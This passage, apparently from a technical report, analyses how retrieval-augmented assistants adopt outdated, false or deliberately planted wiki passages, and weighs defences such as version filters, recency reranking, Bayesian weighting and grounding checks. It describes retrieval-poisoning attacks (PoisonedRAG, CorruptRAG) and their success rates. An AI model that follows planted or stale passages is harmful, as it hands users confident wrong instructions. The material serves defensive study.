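Similarity ranking is an obstacle for a saboteur too, because a planted page has to outrank the genuine ones. According to the PoisonedRAG study by Zou and colleagues, which first appeared in 2024 and then at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, the search must return the planted text for the chosen question, and the text must lead the model to the chosen wrong answer. Texts that met only one of these conditions rarely worked. On one set of questions, the model gave the chosen wrong answer 3% of the time when the search always returned the planted texts but they contained no false answer. The rate was 2% when the texts were tuned to sway the model but not to rank well, and so never reached it.

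For the main test, the researchers took 100 questions with short factual answers from each of three public collections and assigned each question a wrong answer. The attacker could add five texts per question to a corpus of 2.7 to 8.8 million passages, but could not read the corpus or query the language model. For each question, the search passed the top five texts to the language model. In the stricter of two settings, where the attacker did not know the embedding model either, the system using Google's PaLM 2 gave the chosen wrong answer to 97%, 99% and 91% of the questions in the three collections.

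These rates describe an easy case for the attacker. There were as many planted texts as places in the top five, and planted texts filled between 89% and 100% of those places. The model therefore read little or nothing that contradicted them. Zou and colleagues also varied the number of planted texts among the five that the model received:

| Question collection | 1 of 5 planted | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
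|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

Succeeding with one planted text among ten retrieved should be harder still, because that text has only one chance to reach the top ten and up to nine other passages may contradict it. The closest measurement has the same proportion, with about five planted texts among 50 retrieved, and the success rate on HotpotQA was still 41%. The rate for one among ten could well be lower, because those five texts supported one another and a single text would have no such support.

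Most wrong pages have no attacker behind them, but a false page can rank high without special skill from its author. The researchers also tested texts that simply stated the false answer, with no added effort to make them rank well. These still took 48%, 99% and 36% of the top five places in the three collections. *Architecture Matters* (2026) compares four RAG designs, three of which retrieved a plainly inserted text for about 61.5% of questions. All these texts addressed the test question directly, which an ordinary wiki page might not do.

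Planted texts rarely affect questions that the attacker did not choose. Among 1,000 such questions, only 0.3% retrieved a planted text, so a company that tests its assistant on a random sample of questions would probably notice nothing. It would be better to test the questions where a wrong answer is dangerous and record what the search returns. *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* uses two measures: the rank of the planted document, and its similarity score minus that of the best clean document. The same measures work for outdated pages. The retired ShelfScan guide scores only 0.005 higher than the current one, so a small change to the ranking would reverse their order.

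### Filters on version and status

A filter excludes chunks before the search ranks them. It uses labels that the indexing software stores with each chunk, such as the product, the version, the environment (test or live) and the status (current, retired or draft). If the supervisor's search covers only chunks with the status "current", the version 2 guide won't appear in the results, however similar it is to the question.

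Filtering by version works only if the question includes one. The engineer who asks which version the orders database runs cannot include it, because she does not know it yet. A status filter would help if somebody had marked the old page as retired. Similarly, the question about customers' payments does not include the word "live". The assistant could assume that people mean the live system unless they mention testing. But a developer who forgot to mention it would then get the live address and might charge real customers, so asking which system the user means is safer.

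Filters depend on accurate labels. VersionRAG's overall accuracy fell from 90% to 74% when Huwiler and colleagues used the smallest language model to prepare the documents and the largest to answer the questions. A wiki's owner must also decide what to do with unlabelled pages. Excluding them will remove some pages that contain the only correct answer, while including them lets in pages that went stale because nobody maintained them. Even with accurate labels, a filter for version 4 will exclude a step in the version 3 guide that still applies if nobody copied it into the newer guide.

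The altered shutdown runbook would pass any of these filters. It has the right product and environment, and its status is "current".

### Keyword search combined with embeddings

Keyword search scores a passage by the words it shares with the question and gives rare words more weight. It works well for exact strings such as "pay-live" or "15.14.0", which an embedding blends into the general subject. But embeddings find passages that express the same idea in other words. Many systems run both searches and merge the two ranked lists.

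Adding keyword search should help when a user names an exact version, host or error code. It does less for the supervisor's question, which contains no such string. Even if she asked about version 4, keyword search could still match the retired guide, because its banner directs readers to "version 4". Keyword search also doesn't protect against false statements on the right subject. In Pan and colleagues' study, it retrieved the fabricated Wikipedia passages and ranked them high. In the VersionRAG tests, ordinary RAG ranked chunks by embeddings alone, so its 55% on questions about a named version does not show how well it would have done with keyword search.

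### Favoring newer pages

A recency-aware reranker reorders the best matches partly by date. Ahmed and colleagues tested one as part of their study of outdated documents. It takes the four most similar documents and gives each document d the score

s(d, q) = 0.5 cos(d, q) + 0.5 r(d) + 0.1 I(d),

where cos(d, q) is the cosine similarity to the question q. The term r(d) is the document's year, rescaled so that the oldest year in the index becomes 0 and the newest becomes 1. I(d) is 1 if the document has explicit wording about one piece of guidance replacing another, and otherwise 0. A company that copies this rule should make sure that the bonus goes to pages that replace others, and not to pages with a banner announcing their own replacement.

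Suppose the ShelfScan guides date from 2019, 2022 and 2025, and the index contains nothing older than 2019 or newer than 2025. Without the bonus, the retired guide scores 0.5 × 0.989 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.49, and the current guide scores 0.5 × 0.984 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.99. The difference in date far outweighs the 0.005 difference in similarity.

The effect was smaller in the experiment. For each question, the index held one current document and two outdated ones. The table shows how often a correct answer given without any document became wrong after retrieval, first with plain search and then with the reranker.

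| Subject and model | Accurate dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

With accurate dates, the reranker reduced the errors by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. More than half of the previously correct answers still turned wrong. Rescaling the years may be part of the reason. In an index that covers 40 years, a three-year gap changes the score by only 0.5 × 3/40, or about 0.04, and the date makes no difference between two documents from the same year. Without dates, none of the changes was significant. With incorrect dates, the reranker never selected the current document, which is worse than plain search.

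The dates on wiki pages are often misleading. Many wikis record when somebody last edited a page, so fixing a typo in the retired ShelfScan guide would give it the latest date of the three. Moving a wiki to new software can give every page the same date. The useful date is when the guidance took effect or stopped applying, and somebody has to enter it.

Favoring newer pages selects the wrong page when the newest one is wrong, even if the dates are accurate. In the experiment, the newest document was always correct by design. At Larkfield, the guide for new staff that gives the test address for payments is newer than the payments page it came from. The saboteur's edit makes the runbook one of the newest pages on the wiki, so it would outrank an older, correct copy stored elsewhere. A draft for ShelfScan version 5 could be newer than any guide for a version the scanners run.

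Old pages can also be the right ones. In the VersionRAG example, a user who asks about Node.js 15.14.0 needs the manual for that version, and favoring the newest manual would produce the wrong answer. The same would happen at a site that still runs ShelfScan 3. Some procedures are old because they have never needed correction, and last week's fire drill notes should not outrank them.

It is therefore safer to filter by version and status first and to use the date only to choose between pages that pass both filters. Ahmed and colleagues' reranker also flags documents that are almost equally similar to the question but have conflicting dates. When it does, an assistant could show the user both pages with their dates. For the ShelfScan question, the supervisor would see a 2019 guide beside a 2025 one and could check which version her scanner runs.

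## How a model weighs a wrong passage against its own knowledge and other passages

Adoption, the third factor in the chain, depends on how the model weighs a wrong passage against its own memory and the other passages in the prompt. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, shows how much weight each deserves.

### The arithmetic of one wrong passage

Suppose a question has two candidate answers, A and B, and A is right. Passages in the corpus give the right answer 95% of the time. A passage that gives B would then turn up with probability 0.05 if A is true and 0.95 if B is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the reader's odds on A by the ratio of these two numbers:

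new odds = old odds × 0.05 / 0.95 = old odds / 19.

A passage that gives A multiplies the odds by 19 instead.

If the question is about a public fact, such as the default port of a well-known database program, the model may start by giving A a 90% probability, or odds of 9 to 1. One wrong passage cuts those odds to 9 to 19, or about 32%. Larkfield's payment endpoint was never in the model's training data, so A starts at 50% for that question, and an equally strong wrong passage lowers it to 5%.

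| Passages in the prompt | Public fact | Private fact |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 50% |
| One wrong | 32% | 5% |
| One right, one wrong | 90% | 50% |
| One right, three copies of one wrong page, mistaken for independent sources | 2.4% | 0.3% |
| The same four passages, with the copies counted as one source | 90% | 50% |

One right and one wrong passage cancel out and return the model to its starting point, which for a private fact is even odds between the two answers. Copies of the wrong passage do far more damage. Three engineers who paste the same line from the payments page add no new evidence, but a model that counts their pages as independent sources will give the wrong address a probability close to 1. The effect is worse for real questions, which have more than two possible answers, because independent authors would rarely make the same mistake and their agreement therefore looks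 more convincing.

An ideal reader who trusts the corpus at 95% would therefore often give the wrong answer after one wrong passage, even about a fact it knew fairly well. Following the corpus can be reasonable, and the same arithmetic lets a correct page override an outdated memory. The error is in the estimate of reliability. A wiki might be right 95% of the time on average, but a page about software versions that nobody has edited for three years might be right only 60% of the time. A wrong passage from that page would multiply the odds of the right answer by 0.40/0.60, so a model that began with 90% confidence in that answer would still have 86%. If the model recognised that a line was about the test server, the line would not change its odds on the live address.

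Language models don't carry out this calculation, but experiments show where their answers match it and where they don't. According to *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham and Tran, 2026), Longpre and colleagues formally described knowledge conflicts in 2021. They replaced the answer in a passage with another name, so that it contradicted what a question-answering model had learned. Later studies found that large models followed a coherent passage even when it contradicted their own knowledge. In ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark built on altered documents, models did this more readily when they were less confident in their own answers, as they should under Bayes' rule.

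### Documents that used to be right

Ahmed and colleagues used real outdated guidance from 317 reversals, cases where an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. Of these, 100 are in law, 87 in medicine, 70 in online platform policies and 60 in software. A typical reversal is the US Supreme Court's 2024 decision to end four decades of judicial deference to federal agencies.

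The researchers took each question that a model answered correctly on its own, added one outdated document, and counted how often the answer became wrong. The neutral prompt showed the document under a heading with its year and gave no advice on how to use it. The "follow" prompt described the document as the most current one and told the model to prefer it wherever it conflicted with the model's own knowledge.

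| Model and prompt | Medicine | Law | Software | Platform policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, neutral | 36% | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, follow | 76% | 62% | 35% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, neutral | 30% | 17% | 16% | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, follow | 66% | 20% | 29% | 42% |
| Qwen2.5 72B, follow | 85% | 61% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, follow | 91% | 35% | 17% | 41% |

Each percentage comes from 37 to 75 questions, so small differences mean little. Even under the neutral prompt, one outdated document made 15% to 44% of correct answers wrong. The instruction to follow documents raised the rate in every subject for both small models and roughly doubled it in medicine. The larger models were not consistently safer.

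A heading that calls a document current can mislead a model even without giving an instruction. On the medical questions, Qwen2.5 7B's rate rose from 37% to 61% when the heading described the outdated document as the most current one. Llama 3.1 8B's rate rose only from 30% to 34%. Wikis contain many pages titled "current procedure" that are years out of date.

Knowing the correct answer gave GPT-5.5 little protection in medicine. Without documents, it answered 92–100% of the questions correctly, depending on the subject, but adding one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The same test overturned 12 of 46 correct answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy. The paper does not state outright which prompt GPT-5.5 received. If it was the follow prompt, the model was partly following instructions, and the medical figure would overstate the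 risk under a neutral prompt.

Leaving out retrieval would not solve the problem, because models are less accurate on recent changes, the facts for which people most need documents. In a separate comparison of 12 models, most were right about nearly all of the medical reversals from years ago, but their accuracy on recent ones ranged from 61% for Qwen2.5 7B to 90% for DeepSeek V3. When six Qwen and Llama models were given the up-to-date document with the follow prompt, each answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly.

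### Dates and validity boundaries

For 50 of the reversals, official sources made clear when the old guidance stopped applying. Ahmed and colleagues showed each model the same old document twice, once with a question dated before the change and once with the same question dated after it. The model had to choose between the old answer and the new one, and was not told to follow the document. A model that made no mistakes would always pick the old answer for the earlier date and never for the later one, a difference of 100 percentage points.

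| Model | Dates only | End of validity stated in a sentence | End of validity stated in a small table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

The scores with dates only are low partly because the two dates don't show whether anyone replaced the guidance in between. With an explicit validity boundary, the large models switched answers almost perfectly. The small ones improved much less, so a company that runs a small model on its own servers should not rely on validity boundaries alone.

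In the two large models, the researchers also copied the internal representation of the question's date from one prompt into the other, and the model's preference between the two answers changed with it. Copying the representation of the document's own date changed almost nothing. The models therefore used the stated boundary by comparing it with the question's date. For Larkfield, adding "applies until the move to ShelfScan 3 in March 2022" to every chunk of the old reset guide would help a large model far more than adding "last edited in 2019".

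### True statements about something else

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared false statements with out-of-scope ones. One of its 959 multiple-choice questions might ask for California's minimum wage on January 1, 2015. The out-of-scope passage correctly gives the wage for January 1, 2016. The false passage gives that same amount as the 2015 wage, so both passages support the same wrong option. The other options are the right answer, two more wrong answers and "insufficient information". The prompt did not advise the models on how to use the passages.

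The researchers tested six open-weight models: Qwen3 at 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B. They measured the adoption rate on questions that each model had answered correctly on its own. The rate averaged 75.4% with the false passage and 29.3% with the out-of-scope passage. OLMo 2 raises the second average considerably because it adopted the out-of-scope value in 72.8% of cases, compared with 16–26% for the other five models.

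Confusion between things with similar names was especially common. The out-of-scope rate was 73.6% for questions about different entities that share a name, compared with 7.6% for one set of questions about places. The two groups of questions came from different collections, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap. A company whose test and live systems have almost the same name should still expect this kind of confusion.

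Every out-of-scope passage in this test stated its year, place or entity. Larkfield's payment address reaches the model without its heading, so the model has no mismatch to detect, and 75.4% is probably a better guide to the address's effect than 29.3%.

### A right passage beside the wrong one

When Wang and colleagues added the correct passage, the rate at which models adopted the wrong passage's answer fell to 0.9% for out-of-scope passages but only to 21.0% for false ones. An out-of-scope passage can be consistent with the correct one. For example, California's wages for 2015 and 2016 can both be right, and the model only has to match the year. A false passage contradicts the correct one, so by Bayes' rule the two should cancel and leave the model with the answer it would give without either passage. About a fifth of the time, the models gave the false passage's answer instead.

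The false passage misled the models in 38.1% of cases when it came before the correct passage and in 3.9% when it came after, and all six models showed this pattern. Both passages followed the question in the prompt, so the first passage was also the nearest to the question. The models may have favored it for either reason, and the experiment can't distinguish between them.

Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *HoH*, found that outdated passages are also much more harmful than irrelevant ones. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia, used language models to write questions about facts that had changed, and tested 10,000 of these questions. The prompt gave the current date and each passage's last modification time, and told the model to prioritize the most recent information. The table compares two sets of four passages, ranked by relevance. Both sets contained the correct passage, but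 the second had an outdated passage in place of an irrelevant one. In the remaining cases, the model expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct passage and three irrelevant ones | Correct passage, outdated passage and two irrelevant ones |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.7% right, 4.6% wrong | 80.8% right, 14.6% wrong |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.4% right, 5.2% wrong | 68.5% right, 19.4% wrong |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.2% right, 4.1% wrong | 53.7% right, 19.9% wrong |

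Wrong answers became three to five times as common, even though the prompt contained the correct passage, the dates and an instruction about how to use them.

The best passage order differed between models. With only the correct passage and an outdated one in the prompt, Llama 3.1 70B got 90.1% right when the correct passage came first and 75.1% when it came last. Qwen2.5 7B did better with the correct passage last (70.0%) than first (42.1%). Most systems simply list passages by rank, but the order is worth testing on the model being used.

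### Noticing a problem and answering wrongly anyway

A model sometimes relies on a passage even when it can recognize that the passage is outdated or off the subject. For a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues separately asked their models whether each out-of-scope passage applied to the question. The models correctly judged that it did not in 62.4% of cases, but in 20.3% of those cases they had still chosen the wrong value when answering the question itself. When they judged that the passage did apply, they had chosen the wrong value in 66.1% of cases.

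Ahmed and colleagues found a wider gap when they instructed Llama 3.1 8B to follow documents. The model labelled all 87 outdated medical documents as superseded when asked about their status. With these documents in the prompt, it still answered 35 of 53 questions wrongly, although it had known the answers. It also labelled 39 of the 87 up-to-date documents as superseded, so its labels only partly separated outdated documents from current ones.

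In both experiments, the judgment and the answer came from separate requests, so the model may not have checked whether the passage applied when it wrote its answer. A system could therefore check each passage in a separate step and remove those that fail before the model answers. With models like these, the check would miss more than a third of the out-of-scope passages, and a model that rejects passages as readily as Llama 3.1 8B would also discard many good ones.

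Ouyang and colleagues found the same weakness in Llama 3.1 70B. The model answered wrongly in 4.2% of cases when it recognised both the current passage as current and the outdated one as outdated, and in 72.7% when it recognised neither. When it recognised only the outdated passage, it still answered wrongly in 35.9% of cases.

### Four designs with the same model

Most of these experiments put one to four passages into a single prompt. *Architecture Matters* instead compared complete systems. All four used GPT-5-mini, a commercial reasoning model, to answer 921 factual questions from a corpus of 2.68 million Wikipedia passages:

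- ordinary RAG, which reads the ten highest-ranked passages once
- an agent, which can rephrase the question and search again
- a debate system, which assigns each of ten passages to a separate copy of the model, lets the copies discuss their answers and has a further copy write the result
- a recursive system, which writes small programs to sort through all the passages on the subject, typically about 2,600

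The experiment added one false passage per question, in one of two forms. The plain form stated the false answer in ordinary encyclopedic prose. The other form, from the CorruptRAG attack, also dismissed the sources of the right answer as out of date. The last two columns of the table cover only questions that the system had answered correctly without the false passage and for which it then retrieved that passage.

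| Design | Correct without a false passage | Misled by a plain false passage | Misled by CorruptRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 92.0% | 49.3% | 81.9% |
| Agent | 92.4% | 14.9% | 43.8% |
| Debate system | 56.6% | 44.7% | 45.5% |
| Recursive system | 91.5% | 16.1% | 24.4% |

The plain passages can stand in for ordinary errors, because they contain nothing meant to persuade a reader to trust them over other sources. But a language model wrote them to answer the test question wrongly, so they probably address it more directly than a neglected wiki page would.

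One false passage among ten misled ordinary RAG half the time, perhaps because often only one other passage contradicted it. The selection of questions guaranteed only that at least one of the ten original passages contained the right answer, and the others could be about something else. This is still a milder test than PoisonedRAG's, where most of the passages in the prompt were planted.

The agent did much better than ordinary RAG against plain errors, though it was modestly slower, with a median response time of 11.0 seconds compared with 6.4. Its further searches probably brought in more passages that supported the right answer. This advantage would shrink on a wiki where the error has been copied to several pages, because another search would find the copies. The agent was less resistant to CorruptRAG. When the attack succeeded, 63% of the agent's wrong answers repeated the attack's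 language about outdated or incorrect sources, compared with 34% for ordinary RAG.

The recursive system resisted CorruptRAG best, but it read about 260 times as many passages as ordinary RAG, and its median response took 79.5 seconds. The experiment doesn't show whether it did better because it compared sources better or because it read more correct passages.

The debate system failed to give a definite answer to 41.4% of the questions even when the corpus contained no false passage. In most of these cases it listed several answers without choosing one. The system was a reimplementation that differed somewhat from the original and was far less accurate than the original's published results, so this is weak evidence against debate in general. It does show how a low rate of wrong answers can mislead a buyer, because a system that often declines to answer will make fewer mistakes, but its users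 will go back to searching the wiki themselves.

### Whether to follow the documents or resist them

Researchers disagree about what a model should do when a document contradicts its own knowledge. Some train or prompt models to follow the documents, which is an obvious choice for a company assistant installed to answer from the company's wiki. Others let the model rely mainly on its own knowledge, because a model that follows the documents will repeat their errors.

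Wang and colleagues tested a careful version of the first approach, a context-faithful instruction. They told six models to answer only from passages that applied to the question, without using outside knowledge to correct those passages, and to abstain if no passage applied or if the applicable ones conflicted.

| Passages in the prompt | Response | Neutral prompt | Context-faithful instruction |
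|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope only | Wrong value from the passage | 29.3% | 15.1% |
| Out-of-scope only | Right answer | 56.8% | 7.0% |
| Out-of-scope only | Abstention | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False only | Wrong value from the passage | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| False and correct | Abstention | 1.7% | 44.5% |
| Out-of-scope and correct | Right answer | 98.8% | 93.8% |
| Correct only | Right answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |

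The instruction roughly halved the errors from out-of-scope passages, but it made the models abstain much more often. It could do little when the only passage was a false one, because that passage does apply to the question and a model that follows the instruction has to repeat the false value. The instruction also reduced the number of right answers when the models were given the correct passage, either alone or with an out-of-scope one.

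Pham and Tran, in an October 2026 proposal, argue that any rule fixed in advance is the wrong approach. They support this with a benchmark called GRACE, which gives a model the same question with facts that are right, incomplete, wrong, or a mix of right and wrong. The score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, methods that followed the supplied facts, or left the choice to the model, scored 64 to 72 when the facts were right and −57 to −74 when they were wrong. Methods that relied mainly on the model's own knowledge avoided such losses, but two of them scored only 40 and 1 when the facts were right.

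Let π be the share of cases in which the supplied documents are right. The average score of a fixed rule is then

S(π) = π × S(right documents) + (1 − π) × S(wrong documents),

which is a straight line. Take a rule that scores 70 with right documents and −65 with wrong ones, and another that ignores the documents and always scores 10. At π = 0.95, following the documents scores about 63 and is clearly better. At π = 0.5 it scores 2.5 and is worse. The lines cross at about π = 0.56. Someone who knows π can choose the better rule on either side of that point, and can do better still by weighing the evidence for each question separately.

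A large disagreement between a document and a model's own knowledge means that one of them is wrong, but it doesn't indicate which. AdaCAD, one of the methods that Pham and Tran tested, nevertheless gives a document more influence the more it changes the model's prediction. When Llama 3.1 8B read wrong facts about questions it could answer by itself, it answered 19.9% of them incorrectly without AdaCAD and 69.7% with it. Most of the additional errors were on questions where the model had abstained without AdaCAD. AdaCAD also had the highest score of any method when the facts were right, so a test with only good documents would have made it look like the best choice.

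Their own system applies Bayes' rule to the two sources:

P(document right) / P(model right) = prior ratio × evidence ratio,

where the prior ratio expresses how often each source is right in such conflicts. To obtain evidence about the model's side, the system has the model write down what it knows as short notes, in six separate attempts. A small trained component estimates how far to trust each note. The model then reports separately what the documents support and what it knows. Finally, a selector estimates a probability for each candidate answer, and it abstains if none exceeds 50%.

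The operator can set π as a prior. The researchers trained the selector on data with π = 0.25, or odds of 1 to 3. If an operator sets π = 0.95, or odds of 19 to 1, the system multiplies the odds of every answer from the documents by 19 ÷ (1/3) = 57. An answer the selector had rated at 20% would rise to about 93%. The same system can therefore rely on a well-kept manual and discount a forum if someone sets the prior for each.

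On GRACE as a whole, where a quarter of the cases had entirely correct facts, this system scored 45.3 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B and 35.0 with Llama 3.1 8B. The best other methods scored 29.4 and 27.5, respectively. The system's scores are probably inflated because the researchers developed it on GRACE. On ClashEval, which they had not used for development, it scored −29.1 with Llama. That was more than 10 points better than several methods, but worse than the −9.5 scored by a method that ignores documents. Ignoring documents worked well on that test because 89% of them were altered.

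The proposal is more sensible than a universal rule, but it requires knowing π. Larkfield could estimate π by checking a random sample of the statements its assistant retrieves. One figure for the whole wiki would be too crude, because version numbers are wrong much more often than the head office address. Even a good estimate for each type of page would not identify the one altered runbook among a hundred correct ones.

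### Facts the model has never seen

The main results of Ahmed et al. and Wang et al. cover only questions that the model could answer without documents, so their percentages do not directly apply to questions about a company's private endpoints, versions and procedures.

Published adoption rates probably understate how often models accept a wrong page when it is the only one retrieved. The best evidence comes from Ahmed and colleagues' study, in which models that had failed to answer a medical question correctly by themselves gave the right answer in 97–100% of cases when given an up-to-date document and told to follow it. Those documents were right, but a model that doesn't know the answer has few ways to check, so it would presumably accept a wrong document on a private subject almost as readily.

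Models can sometimes spot false passages about facts they don't know. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, asked models whether a given passage was misinformation. For passages with a simple factual error, GPT-4o answered yes in 91.4% of cases when it knew the fact and 88.2% when it did not. Qwen2.5 72B's rates were 57.2% and 43.8%. These rates cover only false passages, so a model that labeled every passage misinformation would score 100%. The passages also concerned entities in a public database, and a false claim about a public figure may clash with other facts the model knows. Such clashes can't expose an error when the alternatives are equally plausible, as with "version 12" and "version 16", or pay-test and pay-live if nothing explains the names.

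Among tests that present a right and a wrong passage together, the benchmark HoH comes closest to the private case. Its facts changed on Wikipedia between June and November 2024, while Llama 3.1's training data reportedly ended in December 2023, so the two Llama models could not have learned most of the current answers in training but may have learned some of the outdated ones. With both passages present, they answered 69–81% of the questions correctly, which is better than a coin toss, but they had dates to help them choose. Without dates or labels, the order of the passages could easily decide the answer. Wang and colleagues' 21.0% would be too optimistic here, because their models had already learned the right answer.

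The benefit of an explicit validity boundary should carry over well, because a model can compare "valid until March 2022" with today's date without knowing anything about warehouse scanners. The agent's advantage in *Architecture Matters* may only partly carry over, because GPT-5-mini probably knew many of the Wikipedia facts already, and further searches can help only if the wiki contains a correct page. Pham and Tran's proposed system offers the least in this case. In a test on housing law, where the model was often wrong, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, while the same model scored 11.4 by simply reading the text. Pham and Tran had predicted that the gains would disappear where the model has no knowledge to contribute.

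A context-faithful instruction is more attractive for private facts than Wang and colleagues' totals suggest. In their test, it reduced right answers from 56.8% to 7.0% when the only passage was out of scope, because it stopped the models from answering from memory. An assistant has no memory of Larkfield's payment address, so it would lose almost nothing by abstaining when the only passage is about the test system. It could still lose a few right answers when the search had found the correct page. The instruction also works only if the passage makes clear which system it describes. It doesn't help with the shutdown runbook, which applies to the question but is wrong.

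## Why the wrong answer sounds certain

When a model accepts a wrong statement from the wiki, the way it words its answer can make the statement look more reliable than it did there.

### How the model composes the answer

Suppose a Larkfield developer asks how to connect the new checkout program to the payments service. The search returns four chunks:

- the line with host pay-test and port 8443, without its heading
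- a correct explanation of how to get an access key from the security team
- a correct page that sets the time limit for a payment at 30 seconds
- a five-year-old note by an engineer who thinks refunds "probably use the next port up"

A model could plausibly turn these into the following answer, with a link after each step:

1. Get an access key for the checkout program from the security team.
2. Send payments to host pay-test, port 8443.
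3. Send refunds to host pay-test, port 8444.
4. Set the time limit to 30 seconds and restart the program.

No page at Larkfield contains this procedure. The model put the wrong address between correct instructions from other pages and chose the order. It added the restart itself, because programs often need one to load new settings. It also left out the age of the engineer's note and the word "probably". A developer who knows from experience that steps 1 and 4 are right may therefore trust step 2, although it comes from a different page.

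Step 2 copies an error. Step 3 is a new error that the model inferred from old material; refunds at Larkfield have their own host. The new error is harder to trace and fix. Searching the wiki for "pay-test" finds the line behind step 2, but searching for "8444" finds nothing, so an investigator has to work out which chunks the model combined. Amazon said its March 2026 incident involved advice that a tool "inferred" from an outdated wiki, which suggests that the error was inferred rather than copied.

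Some of the tidying comes from instructions in the prompt. *EvidenT* (Kabra, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for company assistants built at the financial data firm Bloomberg, includes the prompt of a simpler method used for comparison. Under this prompt, the model must give complete answers, with steps in a bulleted list. If the documents don't state the answer explicitly, it must summarise whatever is relevant without mentioning that it is only a summary. If several documents contain the same information, the model must give it once and cite them all, so a wrong line copied across three pages would appear with three sources.

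### Grounded answers and true answers

Many systems check whether the retrieved passages support an answer before showing it, but this check can't detect errors in the passages. The table shows four possible answers to the question "Which version does Larkfield's orders database run?" The right answer is 16.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | "16", from a corrected page | "12", from the page nobody updated |
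| Ungrounded | "16", when the only retrieved page gives 12 | "14", which no retrieved page contains |

The check accepts both answers in the top row and rejects both in the bottom row. If the search returns only the outdated page, even a perfect check passes the wrong answer and blocks the right one.

EvidenT is a careful version of such a check. It grew out of a month-long pilot in which 55 employees put about 4,000 questions to an ordinary RAG assistant. The assistant sometimes invented links or cited real documents that did not contain the statement. Even with the right link, employees could struggle to find the relevant text in a long document. Kabra and colleagues therefore wanted readers to be able to trace each statement in an answer to the exact text that supports it.

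In EvidenT, a language model first copies relevant passages word for word from the retrieved documents. Ordinary software then compares each passage p with the document d that it supposedly came from:

overlap(p, d) = (five-word sequences of p that also occur in d) / (all five-word sequences of p).

A 12-word passage contains eight overlapping five-word sequences, and its score is the share of them that appear in the cited document. An exact copy scores 1. If the model changes a word in the middle, five of the eight sequences no longer match and the score falls to 3/8, or about 0.38. That is below the threshold of 0.7, so the software cuts the passage down to the part that matches. If nothing matches, it searches the other retrieved documents, then corrects the link if it finds the passage there and discards the passage if it doesn't. The model then writes the answer from the remaining passages,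 and readers can click a citation to see the source text highlighted.

On about 500 questions from the pilot, EvidenT produced no invented links. The simpler method produced at least one in 31% of answers with Llama 3.1 8B and 18% with Llama 3.3 70B. The share of answers that cited at least one document chosen by experts rose from 52% to 77% with the smaller model and from 73% to 93% with the larger one. EvidenT took about 12 seconds per question, compared with 10 for an ordinary system.

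EvidenT would probably have kept port 8444 out of the developer's answer, because its answers stay very close to the wording of their sources. But "host pay-test, port 8443" would score a perfect 1. The check only prevents the model from misquoting a document, so the paper's claim that it prevents the spread of misinformation in fields such as law and medicine is too strong. Users' ratings are unlikely to expose a wrong document either. In a five-month deployment to more than 200 employees, feedback on helpfulness was 28% better than for the earlier system, but an employee who receives an outdated version number has no reason to rate the answer badly.

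### Tone and calibration

Wrong passages can also affect how sure an answer sounds. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (Yigit-Sert, 2026) tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 factual questions, many about common misconceptions. Each question came with three passages, of which none, one, two or all three were wrong. The clean passages came from Wikipedia, and Llama wrote the wrong ones.

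Yigit-Sert labelled the tone of each answer by hand as hedged (0), neutral (1) or assertive (2), and compared only wrong answers to questions that the model had answered correctly without passages. GPT-4o's wrong answers averaged 1.61 points higher with three wrong passages than with clean ones, and Llama's averaged 1.59 points higher. With one wrong passage among three, the differences were 1.17 and 0.87. Since the scale ends at 2, the wrong answers given with clean passages averaged at most about 0.4, so most of them must have been hedged.

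GPT-4o gave 28 of these wrong answers with clean passages and 42 with three wrong passages. A keyword search selected the clean passages, and many probably didn't contain the answer, which would explain the hedging. A wrong passage supplies a definite answer, so the model has no obvious reason to hedge. Yigit-Sert plausibly concludes that misleading passages make wrong answers look more credible, but no readers rated the answers, and the labels are one person's judgment. The instructions for writing the wrong passages also called for a confident tone without disclaimers, and the models may have imitated that tone. The study doesn't compare the tone of wrong answers with that of right ones.

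Calibration is a stricter test than tone. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

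Suppose Larkfield's assistant states its confidence for 100 answers, first with a clean wiki and then with a contaminated one. These numbers are invented.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right with a clean wiki | Right with a contaminated wiki |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60 | 51 (85%) | 30 (50%) |
| 60% | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) |

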